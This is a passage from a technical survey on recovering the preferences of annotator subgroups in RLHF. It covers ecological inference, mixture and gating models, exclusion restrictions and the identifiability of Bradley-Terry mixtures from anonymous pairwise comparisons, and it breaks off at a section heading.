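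For small subgroups, it matters which error rate the analyst knows. Suppose older annotators make up only 5% of the population, and the company guesses age wrongly for 20% of both younger and older people. The recorded older group then contains 4% of the population who are older and 19% who are younger, so only about one in six of its members is older. Its recorded win rate for the blunt response would be about 0.70, although older annotators prefer the gentle response and their true rate is 0.20.

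Inversion also assumes that, within each true subgroup, mislabelled people have the same preferences as correctly labelled people. That is doubtful if the company guesses age from writing style. Older people who write like younger people may also share their taste in advice. If so, inversion would give the wrong rates even with the right error matrix.

### Labels known only as shares

Sometimes a developer knows how many annotators came from each subgroup but not which answers they gave. An annotation company might report that 70% of the people who worked on a batch were younger, and that the blunt response won 60% of the time. If p is the younger annotators' rate and q the older annotators',

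0.7p + 0.3q = 0.6

By the same reasoning as in the first section's example of partial identification, p must lie between 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 and 0.6/0.7 = 0.86, while q could be anything from 0 to 1. Duncan and Davis published this calculation in 1953, and it is now known as the method of bounds. It assumes only that the shares are correct, and the bounds are sharp, meaning that every value inside them is consistent with the data.

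A second batch with a different composition adds a second equation. Suppose the blunt response won 68% of the time in a batch with 80% younger annotators and 38% in a batch with 30%:

0.8p + 0.2q = 0.68

0.3p + 0.7q = 0.38

The only solution is p = 0.8 and q = 0.2. The algebra is the same as for wrong labels, because batch membership is an imprecise label and the shares are its error matrix. The determinant here is 0.5, so the variance of the estimated p − q is four times that of the difference between the batches' win rates. If the shares were 0.55 and 0.45, the determinant would be 0.1 and the factor would be 100. With more than two batches, an analyst can regress the win rates on the shares, a method called ecological regression that Goodman proposed in 1953. The fitted line gives the older annotators' rate at a share of 0 and the younger annotators' rate at a share of 1.

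The solution depends on a constancy assumption, that each age group has the same win rate in both batches. Suppose the batches come from different countries, and people of all ages like bluntness more in the first. The blunt response's win rate there is 0.66 among younger annotators and 0.76 among older ones. In the second country, the rates are 0.31 and 0.41. The batches' overall win rates are still 0.68 and 0.38, so the equations still give 0.8 for younger annotators and 0.2 for older ones, even though older annotators choose the blunt response more often than younger ones in both countries.

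More batches might not reveal the error. Let s be the share of younger annotators in a batch, and suppose that their rate is a + cs and the older annotators' rate is b + cs, so that everyone is blunter where there are more younger people. The batch's win rate is then

s(a + cs) + (1 − s)(b + cs) = b + (a − b + c)s

This is a straight line, as constancy implies, but its slope is a − b + c instead of the true difference a − b. In the example, a is 0.1, b is 0.2 and c is 0.7, so the true difference is −0.1 and the slope is 0.6. The regression would fit perfectly even with a hundred batches. The line bends only if the batch affects the two subgroups differently. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* (2018) argues that regression can test for this kind of bias, assuming subgroup rates vary randomly between areas, but that most applications skip the tests and offer meaningless measures of fit as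 validation.

### The ecological fallacy

Social scientists often have data on areas when they want to know about people, and they have long known that inferring one from the other can go badly wrong. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, Robinson (1950) compared the two using the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9% of the foreign-born and 3.1% of the native-born were illiterate, which is a correlation of 0.118 between foreign birth and illiteracy. But across the nine census divisions, the correlation between the percentage of residents who were foreign-born and the percentage who were illiterate was −0.619, so anyone who had only the regional percentages would have got the sign wrong. The signs differed because immigrants were less literate than other residents but lived disproportionately in regions where literacy was high.

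The correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.946 across divisions and 0.203 across individuals, so the division-level figure had the right sign but the wrong size. Robinson traced both discrepancies to the same cause. An area's percentages depend only on the totals in the margins of a table, and many different sets of cells add up to the same totals. New England had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents out of 6.7 million. Those totals are consistent with any illiteracy rate among Black residents from 0 to 100%, and the actual rate was about 5%. For white residents, the totals leave a range of only 2.5% to 3.7%. The method of bounds is therefore informative about large majorities but nearly useless for small minorities, which are usually the subgroups a developer has the least data on.

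Later methods try to get more out of the shares. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) compares the main ones. Ecological regression is unbiased only if a subgroup's rate doesn't vary with the composition of the area. The neighbourhood model of 1991 makes the opposite assumption, that rates vary between areas but not between subgroups within an area. King's widely used method of 1997 treats each area's two subgroup rates as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that both rates stay between 0 and 1. Unlike regression, it never returns an impossible rate, but it needs an independence assumption much like Goodman's.

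Elzayn and colleagues propose a weaker assumption, which they call contextual reinforcement: differences between subgroups within an area point the same way as differences between areas within a subgroup. For the two batches above, it would mean that if younger annotators are blunter than older ones in the same batch, people of a given age are also blunter in the batch with more younger annotators. The true difference must then lie between the neighbourhood estimate and the regression estimate. With two batches of equal size, the methods give these results:

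| Method | What the analyst assumes | Younger annotators' rate minus older annotators' |
|---|---|---|
| Method of bounds | Rates lie between 0 and 1 | −0.21 to 0.80 |
| Ecological regression | Each subgroup has the same rate in both batches | 0.60 |
| Neighbourhood model | Subgroups don't differ within a batch | 0.15 |
| Contextual reinforcement | Both kinds of difference point the same way | 0.15 to 0.60 |

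The two point estimates come from the same four numbers but differ by a factor of four, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumption. Contextual reinforcement is enough to establish that younger annotators choose the blunt response more often overall. It would not hold in the two-country example, where older annotators choose the blunt response more often within each country, but both age groups choose it more often in the country with more younger people.

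An analyst can check such an assumption with a modest amount of labelled data. When Elzayn and colleagues estimated Covid-19 vaccination rates by party from US county totals, they linked about a million health records to voter registrations. The linked sample wasn't representative enough to estimate the national rates directly, but it supported the assumed directions. They estimated that 61% to 81% of Democrats and 33% to 56% of Republicans were vaccinated, and their range for the difference was about 67% narrower than the one from the method of bounds. A developer that has subgroup shares for its old batches could do something similar by collecting labels in a few new ones. Another approach is to model the contextual effects. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* allows subgroup rates to change linearly with an area's composition. This makes the rates unidentifiable, so the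 paper derives bounds instead of point estimates.

### Training on labelled comparisons

Zhong and colleagues' guarantees for multi-party RLHF apply when every comparison is labelled with the correct party. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the two-stage training described in the first section. A party is a lasting source of preferences, either one person or a group, and the aim is a single policy for all parties. The method estimates each party's rewards with a margin of error, scores every candidate policy under the least favourable rewards within those margins, and picks the policy with the highest score. The score can be the average of the parties' rewards, the lowest of them, or their geometric mean, known as Nash welfare.

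Each party's reward is a weighted sum of d features, but the weights of all M parties vary along only r shared directions. If each party supplies n comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − δ the typical error in its predicted reward gaps is at most a constant times

√[ (r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n ]

Fitting each party separately gives an error of about √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons per party. With 4,000 features (d), three shared directions (r) and 1,000 parties (M), sharing reduces the error by a factor of about 3.5 if the unspecified constants are similar. With three parties, the d r² log d / M term is far larger than d, and the theorem gives no improvement over separate fits. The theorem also requires n to be much larger than d, so each party would have to supply well over 4,000 comparisons. A developer with a few demographic labels therefore has too few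 parties to benefit, and treating every annotator as a party would leave too few comparisons per party.

The guarantee for the final policy also depends on coverage, because it multiplies the error above by a coefficient that grows if the best policy's responses have features that some party's comparisons rarely varied. Coverage also matters in a version of the method for preferences that no reward can represent, such as a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There, the margin of error for each pair depends on the party that answered it least often, so 10,000 answers from one party and 50 from another give the same margin as 50 from each.

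Zhong and colleagues also simulated 24 parties in three clusters with different preferences, choosing among nine responses to each of three prompts. Every party compared each of eight responses with the ninth, so the comparisons connected all nine. Some parties supplied twice as many comparisons as others. Their method achieved higher Nash welfare than separate fits at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. Two models that ignored the labels had much lower Nash welfare at every sample size. One of them weighted every party equally, so the unequal numbers of comparisons do not explain the gap. The simulated parties followed the assumed reward model and no answers were mislabelled, so the simulation shows what labels can add under ideal conditions.

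The results of Ali and colleagues' experiment with human raters are more modest. They first estimated how ratings varied with each demographic feature while holding the others fixed. Men's odds of rating a response as toxic were 0.82 times women's, so if a woman had a 50% chance of calling a response toxic, an otherwise similar man would have a 45% chance. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 27% greater among conservatives than among liberals and 44% greater among Black than among White participants. Seven of the 70 demographic coefficients had p-values of 0.01 or less, compared with about one expected by chance.

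However, subgroups that differ in their rating levels may not differ in their preferences. A subgroup that rates every response as more emotionally aware may still rank the responses in the same order as everyone else, and a pairwise comparison records only the order. Training a separate model on each subgroup's ratings is a better test of whether the difference matters. The study did this with DPO, treating the higher-rated response as preferred and the lower-rated one as rejected. Each contrast used equal numbers of ratings from the two subgroups. The study repeated the training on seven base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and scored the results with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

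Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the score by 0.049, and training on White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046. All three differences were statistically significant. The last two are in the opposite direction from the ratings themselves, in which conservative and Black participants gave higher scores for emotional awareness. More generous raters may distinguish less sharply between good and poor responses, which would give DPO a weaker signal. If so, the trained models reflect how a subgroup uses the rating scale as well as what it prefers.

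The effects are also small compared with those of other choices in the same study. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 relative to the untuned models. Converting the five-point scale to a binary one shrank that improvement by 0.044, and replacing the individual ratings with a majority vote shrank it by 0.084. Both changes mattered more than whether the ratings came from women or men. The direction of the subgroup effects was consistent across the seven base models, but this doesn't test whether it would hold with different annotators. Black participants gave at most 690 ratings per quality, so another sample of the same size could produce a noticeably different gap.

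## What can annotator features identify without subgroup labels?

A dataset may record each annotator's age, country and education but not the division that matters to a developer, such as who wants blunt advice and who wants gentle advice. An analyst can model preferences as a function of the prompt, the responses and the annotator's features, which gives the average preference among people who share those features. This requires few assumptions, but the average hides any differences between subgroups among those people. Alternatively, the analyst can use the features as evidence of which latent subgroup each annotator belongs to, then estimate what each subgroup prefers. This requires an assumption about how the features relate to subgroup membership and preferences, and even then the data usually narrow each subgroup's preferences only to a range.

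### Average preferences at each feature value

A reward model can take the annotator's features z as an extra input. For a prompt x,

P(A over B | x, z) = σ(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z))

With unlimited data, the analyst could count how often people with each feature value choose A, without using a model. As with labelled subgroups, this requires people with each feature value of interest to answer the same pairs, a condition called *overlap*. Without overlap, any prediction for people with the missing feature values is an extrapolation.

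Real datasets also contain combinations of features that are possible but rare. Six age bands, two genders, four levels of education and 20 countries make 960 combinations, so a pool of 1,000 annotators averages about one person per combination. Analysts commonly adjust for this by pulling a small group's win rate towards the overall rate, as if the group had supplied m extra answers at that rate. If all four annotators in a group choose the blunt response, the overall rate is 60% and m is 20, the estimate is (4 + 12) / 24 = 0.67 instead of 1. The analyst chooses m based on how much they expect groups to differ, and with only four real answers, that choice affects the estimate more than the answers do.

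Another rule is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, as Zhao, Liu and Xia (2020) do in *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences*. One version of their model multiplies each feature of the response by each feature of the person, so the weight on bluntness can rise or fall with age. They prove that the weights are identified if and only if no personal feature is a weighted sum of the others across the people in the data, and the same holds for the differences between the responses' features.

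In their example of a failure, a carmaker has two cars and data on two buyers. The cheaper car has the worse fuel economy. One set of weights implies that richer buyers are more averse to high prices, and another implies that they are more attracted to them, yet both sets give the same choice probabilities for both buyers. With only two cars, price and fuel economy always change together, so their effects cannot be separated using the choice data. The carmaker can still predict how people will choose between these two cars, but it cannot use the data to make a decision that depends on whether richer buyers are more or less averse to high prices. A developer would have the same problem if its blunt responses were always shorter than its gentle ones by the same amount. The condition is easy to meet with varied data. In a survey of sushi preferences, random samples of ten or more people violated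 it at most 0.23% of the time.

The theory is less settled for models with a separate reward for every item. The review by Fang and colleagues covers features of items and contexts but leaves out differences between annotators because the statistical foundations "remain largely open".

However, even a perfect estimate at each feature value is an average, so it can hide opposing preferences among annotators who share that value, just as a labelled group's win rate can.

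### Features as clues to membership

A *gating model* uses features to predict which latent subgroup a person belongs to:

P(A over B | z) = Σ_k w_k(z) σ(r_k,A − r_k,B)

Machine-learning researchers call this a mixture of experts. Each subgroup's reward model is an expert, and the gate w_k(z) gives the share of people with features z who belong to subgroup k. The usual gate is a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each subgroup and divides by the total so that the shares add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the shares unchanged, so different scores can produce the same shares. *Dendrograms of Mixing Measures for Softmax-Gated Gaussian Mixture of Experts* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists this ambiguity among the long-standing obstacles to estimating these models. Analysts can remove it by fixing one subgroup's score at zero.

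The form of the gate also affects how much data the analyst needs. *Rethinking Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts with* (2026) finds that estimating the gate and the experts takes fewer samples with a sigmoid gate than with a softmax gate. Adding a temperature, which sharpens or flattens the gate, raises the sample requirement to an exponential order, but scoring by Euclidean distance reduces it to a polynomial order.

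In the formula, z appears in the shares but not in the rewards. This is the exclusion restriction, and it has a simple geometric consequence when there are two subgroups. List the win rates on all pairs as a vector, p₁ for the first subgroup and p₂ for the second. If a share w(z) of the people with features z belong to the first subgroup, their win-rate vector is

P(z) = w(z) p₁ + (1 − w(z)) p₂ = p₂ + w(z) (p₁ − p₂)

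As w(z) goes from 0 to 1, this point moves in a straight line from p₂ to p₁. The vectors for younger, middle-aged and older annotators must therefore all lie on the line segment between the two subgroups' vectors.

Suppose the question about the cousin's wedding has a blunt, a gentle and a humorous response. One subgroup, the direct one, chooses blunt over gentle 80% of the time and gentle over humorous 40% of the time, so its vector is (0.8, 0.4). The other subgroup has the opposite preferences, (0.2, 0.6). The direct subgroup makes up 75% of younger annotators and 25% of older ones, so the win rates are (0.65, 0.45) among younger annotators and (0.35, 0.55) among older ones. If the dataset contains equal numbers of younger and older annotators, every pooled win rate is 50%.

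With age recorded, the analyst can draw the line through the two observed points. The direct subgroup must lie at or beyond the younger annotators' point, and the gentle subgroup at or beyond the older annotators' point. The only other limit is that win rates cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. The direct subgroup can therefore be anywhere from (0.65, 0.45) to (1, 0.33), and the gentle subgroup anywhere from (0.35, 0.55) to (0, 0.67). Any combination of the two fits the data perfectly once the shares are adjusted. Four examples are:

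| Possible population | Direct subgroup | Gentle subgroup | Direct share of younger | Direct share of older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone of the same age is alike | (0.65, 0.45) | (0.35, 0.55) | 100% | 0% |
| The true population | (0.80, 0.40) | (0.20, 0.60) | 75% | 25% |
| Only the direct subgroup is extreme | (1.00, 0.33) | (0.35, 0.55) | 46% | 0% |
| Both subgroups are extreme | (1.00, 0.33) | (0.00, 0.67) | 65% | 35% |

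The data don't distinguish the second row from the others, but in every row the direct subgroup prefers blunt to gentle and humorous to gentle, and the gentle subgroup has the reverse preferences. A developer who only needs to know the direction of each subgroup's preferences can therefore learn it from the data, even though the subgroups are exact opposites. The data also identify the ratio of the differences between the subgroups, which are three times as large on the first pair as on the second.

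Henry, Kitamura and Salanié (2014) prove in *Partial identification of finite mixtures in econometric models* that, under the exclusion restriction, J subgroups are identified up to J(J − 1) unknown numbers. With two subgroups there are two unknown numbers, which correspond here to how far along the line each subgroup lies. With three subgroups there are six. These numbers are bounded because all shares and probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. The bounds are sharp, and they tighten as the features produce larger differences in win rates.

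The restriction is partly testable with a third age group, because any two points lie on a line but a third may not. If middle-aged annotators had win rates of (0.50, 0.70), their point would be far above the line, which passes through (0.50, 0.50). Then either there are more than two subgroups or age changes preferences within a subgroup, and the test cannot show which. For discrete outcomes, Henry and colleagues also count the subgroups from the data by adding one to the number of independent directions in which the outcome probabilities vary across feature values. In a table of win rates, this count is a minimum, because three subgroups that lie on one line look like two.

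### Closing the gap

The lower end of the direct subgroup's range comes from the possibility that all younger annotators belong to it. An analyst can do better with a feature value held only by members of one subgroup. For example, suppose everyone who ticks "tell me the truth even if it hurts" on a questionnaire belongs to the direct subgroup, and everyone who ticks "be kind first" belongs to the gentle one. The win rates among these two sets of annotators, (0.8, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6), are the subgroups' own vectors. The direct subgroup's share of younger annotators is then (0.65 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.75.

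However, the analyst has to know that these feature values are pure. Otherwise, the new points only move the near ends of the ranges outwards, and the direct subgroup is only known to lie between (0.8, 0.4) and (1, 0.33). Knowing that a value is pure is equivalent to having subgroup labels for a few people, and the exclusion restriction then lets the analyst generalize from them to everyone else.

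The limits on win rates set the far ends, so a pair on which one subgroup is nearly unanimous helps tighten them. Suppose the direct subgroup picks one response 98% of the time on another pair, and the gentle subgroup picks it 40% of the time. Younger annotators then pick it 83.5% of the time and older ones 54.5%. Points much further along the line would put the direct subgroup's rate on this pair above 100%, so its rate for blunt over gentle can be at most 0.82 instead of 1. If the analyst assumes that the direct subgroup is unanimous on this pair, the estimate is 0.82, close to the true 0.80.

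*Inference on two component mixtures under tail restrictions* (2021) obtains point identification for numerical outcomes by combining the exclusion restriction with a related assumption about the outcome's extreme values. A choice between two responses has no extreme values, so near-unanimous pairs are the closest equivalent. According to *Nonparametric Analysis of Finite Mixtures* (2018), methods that avoid parametric assumptions often need either several observations per person or exclusion and shape restrictions of this kind.

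Parametric assumptions can also close the gap. If each subgroup follows the Bradley-Terry model, its win rates on three responses A, B and C must satisfy

p_AB × p_BC × (1 − p_AC) = (1 − p_AB) × (1 − p_BC) × p_AC

Each rate is a linear function of the position along the line, so this is a cubic equation in the position. It has at most three solutions, unless every point on the line satisfies it. In the wedding example, under the Bradley-Terry model, the direct subgroup chooses blunt over humorous 72.7% of the time and the gentle subgroup 27.3%. The observed rates are 61.4% among younger annotators and 38.6% among older ones. The three solutions are the direct subgroup's vector, the gentle subgroup's vector and the point halfway between them, where all rates are 50%. Neither subgroup can lie between the two observed points, which rules out the halfway point. Both subgroups are therefore identified,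 which would be impossible with anonymous comparisons.

But this identification is weak. If all younger annotators belonged to one Bradley-Terry subgroup, their first two win rates would imply that they choose blunt over humorous 60.3% of the time, and the actual rate is 61.4%. Younger annotators would need to supply about 26,000 answers on each of the three pairs for this discrepancy to be twice its standard error.

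Similarly, a logistic gate assumes that the direct subgroup's share follows an S-shaped curve in age, so that win rates level off at the subgroups' own rates and the analyst can estimate those rates from the bend in the curve. In an age band three quarters of the way from the older group to the younger one, the win rate for blunt over gentle would be 58.0% with the true subgroups and 57.7% with the most extreme subgroups that fit the other two ages. Even if the other rates were known exactly, detecting this difference at two standard errors would take about 74,000 answers from this band. When a gating model yields precise estimates of subgroup preferences from features that only moderately predict membership, most of the precision comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

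Having only pairwise data is a disadvantage here. Zhao and colleagues prove that a two-subgroup mixture of Plackett-Luce models with features is identified, apart from the numbering of the subgroups, if there are four or more items and some people rank all of them. Plackett-Luce models extend Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices from the remaining items. Because the theorem needs these full rankings, it does not apply to datasets that contain only pairs. It also doesn't use the exclusion restriction, since features in the model affect rewards and the subgroups' shares are the same for everyone.

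### When features also change preferences

The exclusion restriction is a strong assumption. Henry and colleagues suggest that geographical variables might satisfy it, because a region may contain more people of one type without changing what that type wants. Age is a doubtful candidate when the preferences are about advice, because older people who like bluntness may like it less strongly than younger people who do.

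Relying on the exclusion restriction when it fails can lead to serious errors. Suppose that half of each age group is in the direct subgroup and half is in the gentle subgroup. In the direct subgroup, younger members choose the blunt response over the gentle one 90% of the time and older members 60%. In the gentle subgroup, the rates are 40% and 10%. The averages are again 0.65 for younger and 0.35 for older annotators. An analyst who relies on the exclusion restriction would conclude that the direct subgroup's share is at least 30 percentage points higher among younger annotators, although it is the same at both ages. The analyst would also put the direct subgroup's rate at 0.65 or more, which is wrong for its older members.

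Models that let features affect both membership and preferences avoid this error, but they leave open how subgroups match across feature values. Even if the analyst knew that the younger camps had rates of 90% and 40% and the older camps 60% and 10%, they couldn't tell which older camp corresponds to which younger one. One subgroup could go from 90% to 60% with age and the other from 40% to 10%, or one could go from 90% to 10% and the other from 40% to 60%. These possibilities differ by a label switch at only one feature value, which, unlike ordinary label switching, changes the conclusion about how each subgroup's preferences vary with age.

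*A finite mixture model approach to regression under covariate misclassification* (2016) describes how two earlier papers dealt with this problem. Jiang and Tanner (1999), working on mixtures of experts, ruled it out by requiring the covariates to fill a continuous region, which lets an analyst follow each subgroup from one age to the next. Grün and Leisch (2008) gave a counterexample with a binary covariate, which has no intermediate values along which to follow a subgroup. Many recorded annotator features, such as employment status, are categorical and do not meet Jiang and Tanner's condition.

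Gormley and Murphy (2008) compared these models on a poll taken a month before the 1997 Irish presidential election. Pollsters asked 1,083 people to rank some or all of the five candidates and recorded each respondent's personal characteristics. Gormley and Murphy used a Plackett-Luce model for the rankings within each latent voting bloc. In different versions, personal characteristics affected bloc membership, preferences within blocs, both or neither. They compared the versions using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters; lower values are better.

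| What the covariates affect | Number of blocs | Covariates chosen | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership only | 4 | Age, satisfaction with the government | 8,491 |
| Membership and preferences | 3 | Age and satisfaction (membership), age (preferences) | 8,512 |
| Neither | 3 | None | 8,513 |
| Preferences only | 1 | Satisfaction with the government | 8,528 |

The best model was the one that satisfies the exclusion restriction. One of its blocs favoured the two conservative candidates, Mary McAleese and Rosemary Scallon, and another favoured the liberal Adi Roche. Older voters were much less likely to be in Roche's bloc than in the conservative one. Compared with voters who had no opinion of the government, dissatisfied voters had 3.5 times the odds of being in the bloc that favoured Mary Banotti, an opposition candidate, rather than the conservative bloc. The 95% confidence interval was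 wide, from 1.07 to 11.43.

The comparison is evidence for the exclusion restriction in that electorate, but not proof. Letting a covariate affect preferences adds four parameters per bloc, one for each candidate except a reference candidate. If the sample is too small, BIC will favor the model without these parameters even when the covariate has a real but small effect. The respondents also gave rankings, and the blocs would have been much harder to find from anonymous pairwise comparisons.

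### Routing between reward models

*MiCRo* applies a gating model to language-model preferences in two stages. In the first, it trains several reward "heads" and a gate on ordinary binary comparisons. The heads are small output layers on a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model, and the gate takes only the prompt as input. A penalty keeps the gate's weights from concentrating on one head.

The prompt affects both the gate and the rewards in this stage, so there is no exclusion restriction. If the blunt response wins more often on career prompts than on grief prompts, the gate may have shifted to a different head, or the same head may reward bluntness more on career prompts. The division between heads therefore depends on the form of the networks and the penalty.

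The second stage adds context, such as a statement of what the user wants, and retrains only the gate. It increases the weight of heads that predicted the user's choice well, using the rule

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−loss / τ)

where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the head gave to the chosen response, and τ controls the size of the adjustment. If two heads start at 0.5 each and gave the chosen response probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their new weights with τ = 1 are 0.75 and 0.25. The gate then learns to produce such weights from the prompt and the context. Because the heads stay fixed, this stage does impose an exclusion restriction: context changes which head applies but not what the head prefers.

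*MiCRo* used 50 examples with context for each criterion, which came to 250 for a dataset called HelpSteer2 and 450 for one called RPR. It compared accuracy at predicting which response is better on each criterion:

| Method | Extra information used | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | None | 0.763 | 0.659 |
| Mixture with fixed weights | None | 0.760 | 0.784 |
| *MiCRo* | 50 examples with context per criterion | 0.783 | 0.822 |
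| ARMO, a model with 8 billion parameters | Over 500,000 fine-grained labels | 0.711 | 0.840 |

Accuracy on RPR varied widely between criteria. The single reward model was right only 33% of the time on scientific rigour and 47% on clarity, worse than guessing, while *MiCRo* reached 81% and 92%. But the single model was more accurate on creativity and storytelling. Its average was poor partly because *MiCRo* left pairs on which all criteria agreed out of the training set. When both methods trained on a much larger general dataset instead, the single model scored 0.800 on RPR and *MiCRo* 0.811.

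*MiCRo* built its conflicting comparisons by turning ratings on criteria such as verbosity and helpfulness into separate choices. Its "subgroups" are therefore criteria, and these experiments are not evidence that a gating model can recover subgroups of people. The context states the relevant criterion almost outright, as in a prompt that asks for a clear answer, so it is close to a pure feature value and far more informative than an annotator's age. *MiCRo* mentions demographic data as a possible kind of context but leaves it to future work.

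### How much demographics explain

Demographic features seem to explain little of the variation in individual judgements. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) found that demographic and other background variables together accounted for less than 10% of the variance in annotations in existing datasets of subjective language tasks. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) added components for demographic groups to models that predict individual annotators' toxicity judgements, but accuracy did not improve significantly. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning language models on annotators' attributes improved predictions, but mainly because the models learned the habits of particular annotators rather than patterns shared by demographic groups.

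Preferences for things other than text can be somewhat more predictable. In Zhao and colleagues' study of 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, adding age, gender and the time taken to complete the questionnaire improved predictions in most settings. But with two or three subgroups and short rankings, the extra features could reduce accuracy because the model overfitted.

A feature that explains little variance can still be useful for identifying subgroups. In the wedding example with equal numbers of younger and older annotators, age explains only 9% of the variance in choices between blunt and gentle (0.15² / 0.25), but that is enough to establish which way each subgroup leans. Even a perfect subgroup label would explain only 36%, because each person's choices are noisy. If the subgroups' win rates were 0.65 and 0.35 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, a perfect label would explain 9%. A figure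 below 10% could therefore mean that demographics predict membership poorly, or that they predict it well but members' choices are noisy.

Estimation from weak features requires many more answers. If the direct subgroup made up 55% of younger and 45% of older annotators, their win rates for blunt over gentle would be 0.53 and 0.47, and age would explain less than 0.4% of the variance. Detecting the difference at two standard errors would take about 550 answers from each age group on that pair, compared with about 20 in the original example. The direct subgroup's rate could then be anywhere from 0.53 to 1. A bias of a few percentage points, such as a difference in how carefully younger and older people read the responses, could account for the whole difference. A developer who can add questions to the annotation form will likely find it more useful to ask people how they like to receive advice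 than to ask for more demographic details.

### Prompts that users choose

Everything so far assumes that annotators with the same features see similar prompts. In data from a deployed product, users write their own prompts. A prompt is evidence about who is asking, but it also affects what a good answer is, so it cannot satisfy the exclusion restriction.

Suppose half of a product's users, the direct subgroup, choose blunt responses over gentle ones 80% of the time, whatever the topic, while the other half choose them 20% of the time. The direct subgroup sends 75% of the prompts about careers and 25% of those about grief. Blunt responses then win 65% of comparisons on career prompts and 35% on grief prompts. A reward model trained on these comparisons would favour bluntness about careers and gentleness about grief, although no user's preference depends on the topic. A quarter of the people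 who ask about each topic would get a tone they dislike.

The same win rates would arise if all users were alike in preferring blunt career advice and gentle responses to grief, and the reward model would then be right. A gate that depends on the prompt, like the one in *MiCRo*'s first stage, can fit both populations equally well. Fang and colleagues point out that the usual analyses assume items are chosen for comparison independently of their rewards, which may not hold in real data.

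Recording annotator features helps only if people with different features send the same prompts. An analyst could then compare younger and older users on each prompt and apply the line argument to that prompt alone. But most prompts are unique, and the resulting shares would describe only the people who send that prompt. Giving randomly chosen users a common set of prompts is more reliable. In the example, the blunt response would win 50% of the time on both topics if the subgroups differ, and 65% on one and 35% on the other if everyone is alike. But people may judge answers to an assigned question about grief differently from answers to a question they asked themselves.

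## Which restrictions on the mixture identify it from anonymous comparisons?

An analyst who has only anonymous comparisons usually assumes a fixed number of subgroups that each follow the Bradley-Terry model. All the win rates then depend on a small number of unknowns, and when enough different responses are compared, there are more win rates than unknowns.

### Counting the unknowns

With n responses, each subgroup has n − 1 unknown rewards, because the analyst can set one reward to zero. If there are two subgroups, the share of one is also unknown, which makes 2n − 1 unknowns in total. The data contain one win rate per pair of responses, for a total of n(n − 1)/2 win rates.

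| Responses | Win rates | Unknowns with two subgroups | Unknowns with three subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 | 17 |
| 7 | 21 | 13 | 20 |

With n responses, K subgroups have Kn − 1 unknowns, and identifying them requires at least 2K + 1 responses. Two subgroups therefore need at least five responses, three need at least seven, and ten need at least 21. With fewer responses, the analyst can change the shares and rewards together without changing any win rate.

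A system with at least as many equations as unknowns can still have more than one solution. For example, x² = 4 is one equation in one unknown, and it has two solutions. Two opposed subgroups of equal size produce a win rate of 50% on every pair, so ten win rates provide no more information about them than one does.

### Two subgroups and five responses

Zhang and colleagues proved that with two subgroups and five or more responses, the equations have exactly two solutions for all populations outside a set of measure zero. The two solutions differ only in which subgroup is labeled number 1.

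The proof starts by replacing each reward r with a strength e^r. The probability that a subgroup with strengths a₁, a₂, … prefers response i to response j is then a_i / (a_i + a_j). Multiplying out the denominators turns the win-rate equations into polynomial equations. By a result from algebraic geometry, almost every system in a family of polynomial systems has no more solutions than a suitably chosen test case. Every population has at least two solutions, the true one and the same one with its subgroups renumbered. Finding a single test case with exactly two solutions therefore proves that almost all populations have only these two.

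Zhang and colleagues chose strengths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for one subgroup and 1, 8, 9, 3, 2 for the other, and gave the first a share of 0.3. They used Magma, a computer algebra program, to confirm that the equations have exactly two solutions, even when complex numbers are allowed.

An unsuitable test case can undercount the solutions because some of them may go to infinity there. For example, the equation (1 − tx)x = 0 has one solution when t = 0, but for every other t it also has the solution x = 1/t, which goes to infinity as t approaches 0. The proof rules this out by rewriting the system in a standard form, called a Gröbner basis, and checking that none of its coefficients is zero in the test case.

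The result extends to more responses one at a time. Once the analyst has solved for the share and for the strengths of the existing responses, a new response adds only two unknowns, its strength in each subgroup. Each of its win rates against an existing response gives an equation that the analyst can rearrange to be linear in the two unknowns and their product, so three such win rates generically determine both strengths. An analyst with 100 responses would need win rates for all ten pairs among five of them, plus three for each of the other 95, or 295 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

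Sometimes the analyst knows the shares from another source, such as a survey. Zhang and colleagues worked through only one such case, a 70/30 split, and again found a single solution for almost all rewards once there are five responses. The numbering of the subgroups is also settled in this case, because they differ in size. The theorem for unknown shares already implies a single solution for almost every known share, since knowing the share can only rule solutions out. But the theorem allows exceptions at particular shares, so a developer who needs certainty about a 60/40 split would have to repeat the computer check for that split.

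Zhang and colleagues left the question open for three or more subgroups. Their method applies in principle, but the polynomial systems grow quickly. They also left open whether a unique solution can be estimated from a reasonable number of answers. Fang and colleagues, reviewing the field in September 2026, still describe mixtures of Bradley-Terry models as "notoriously difficult to analyze".

### Why other papers report the opposite

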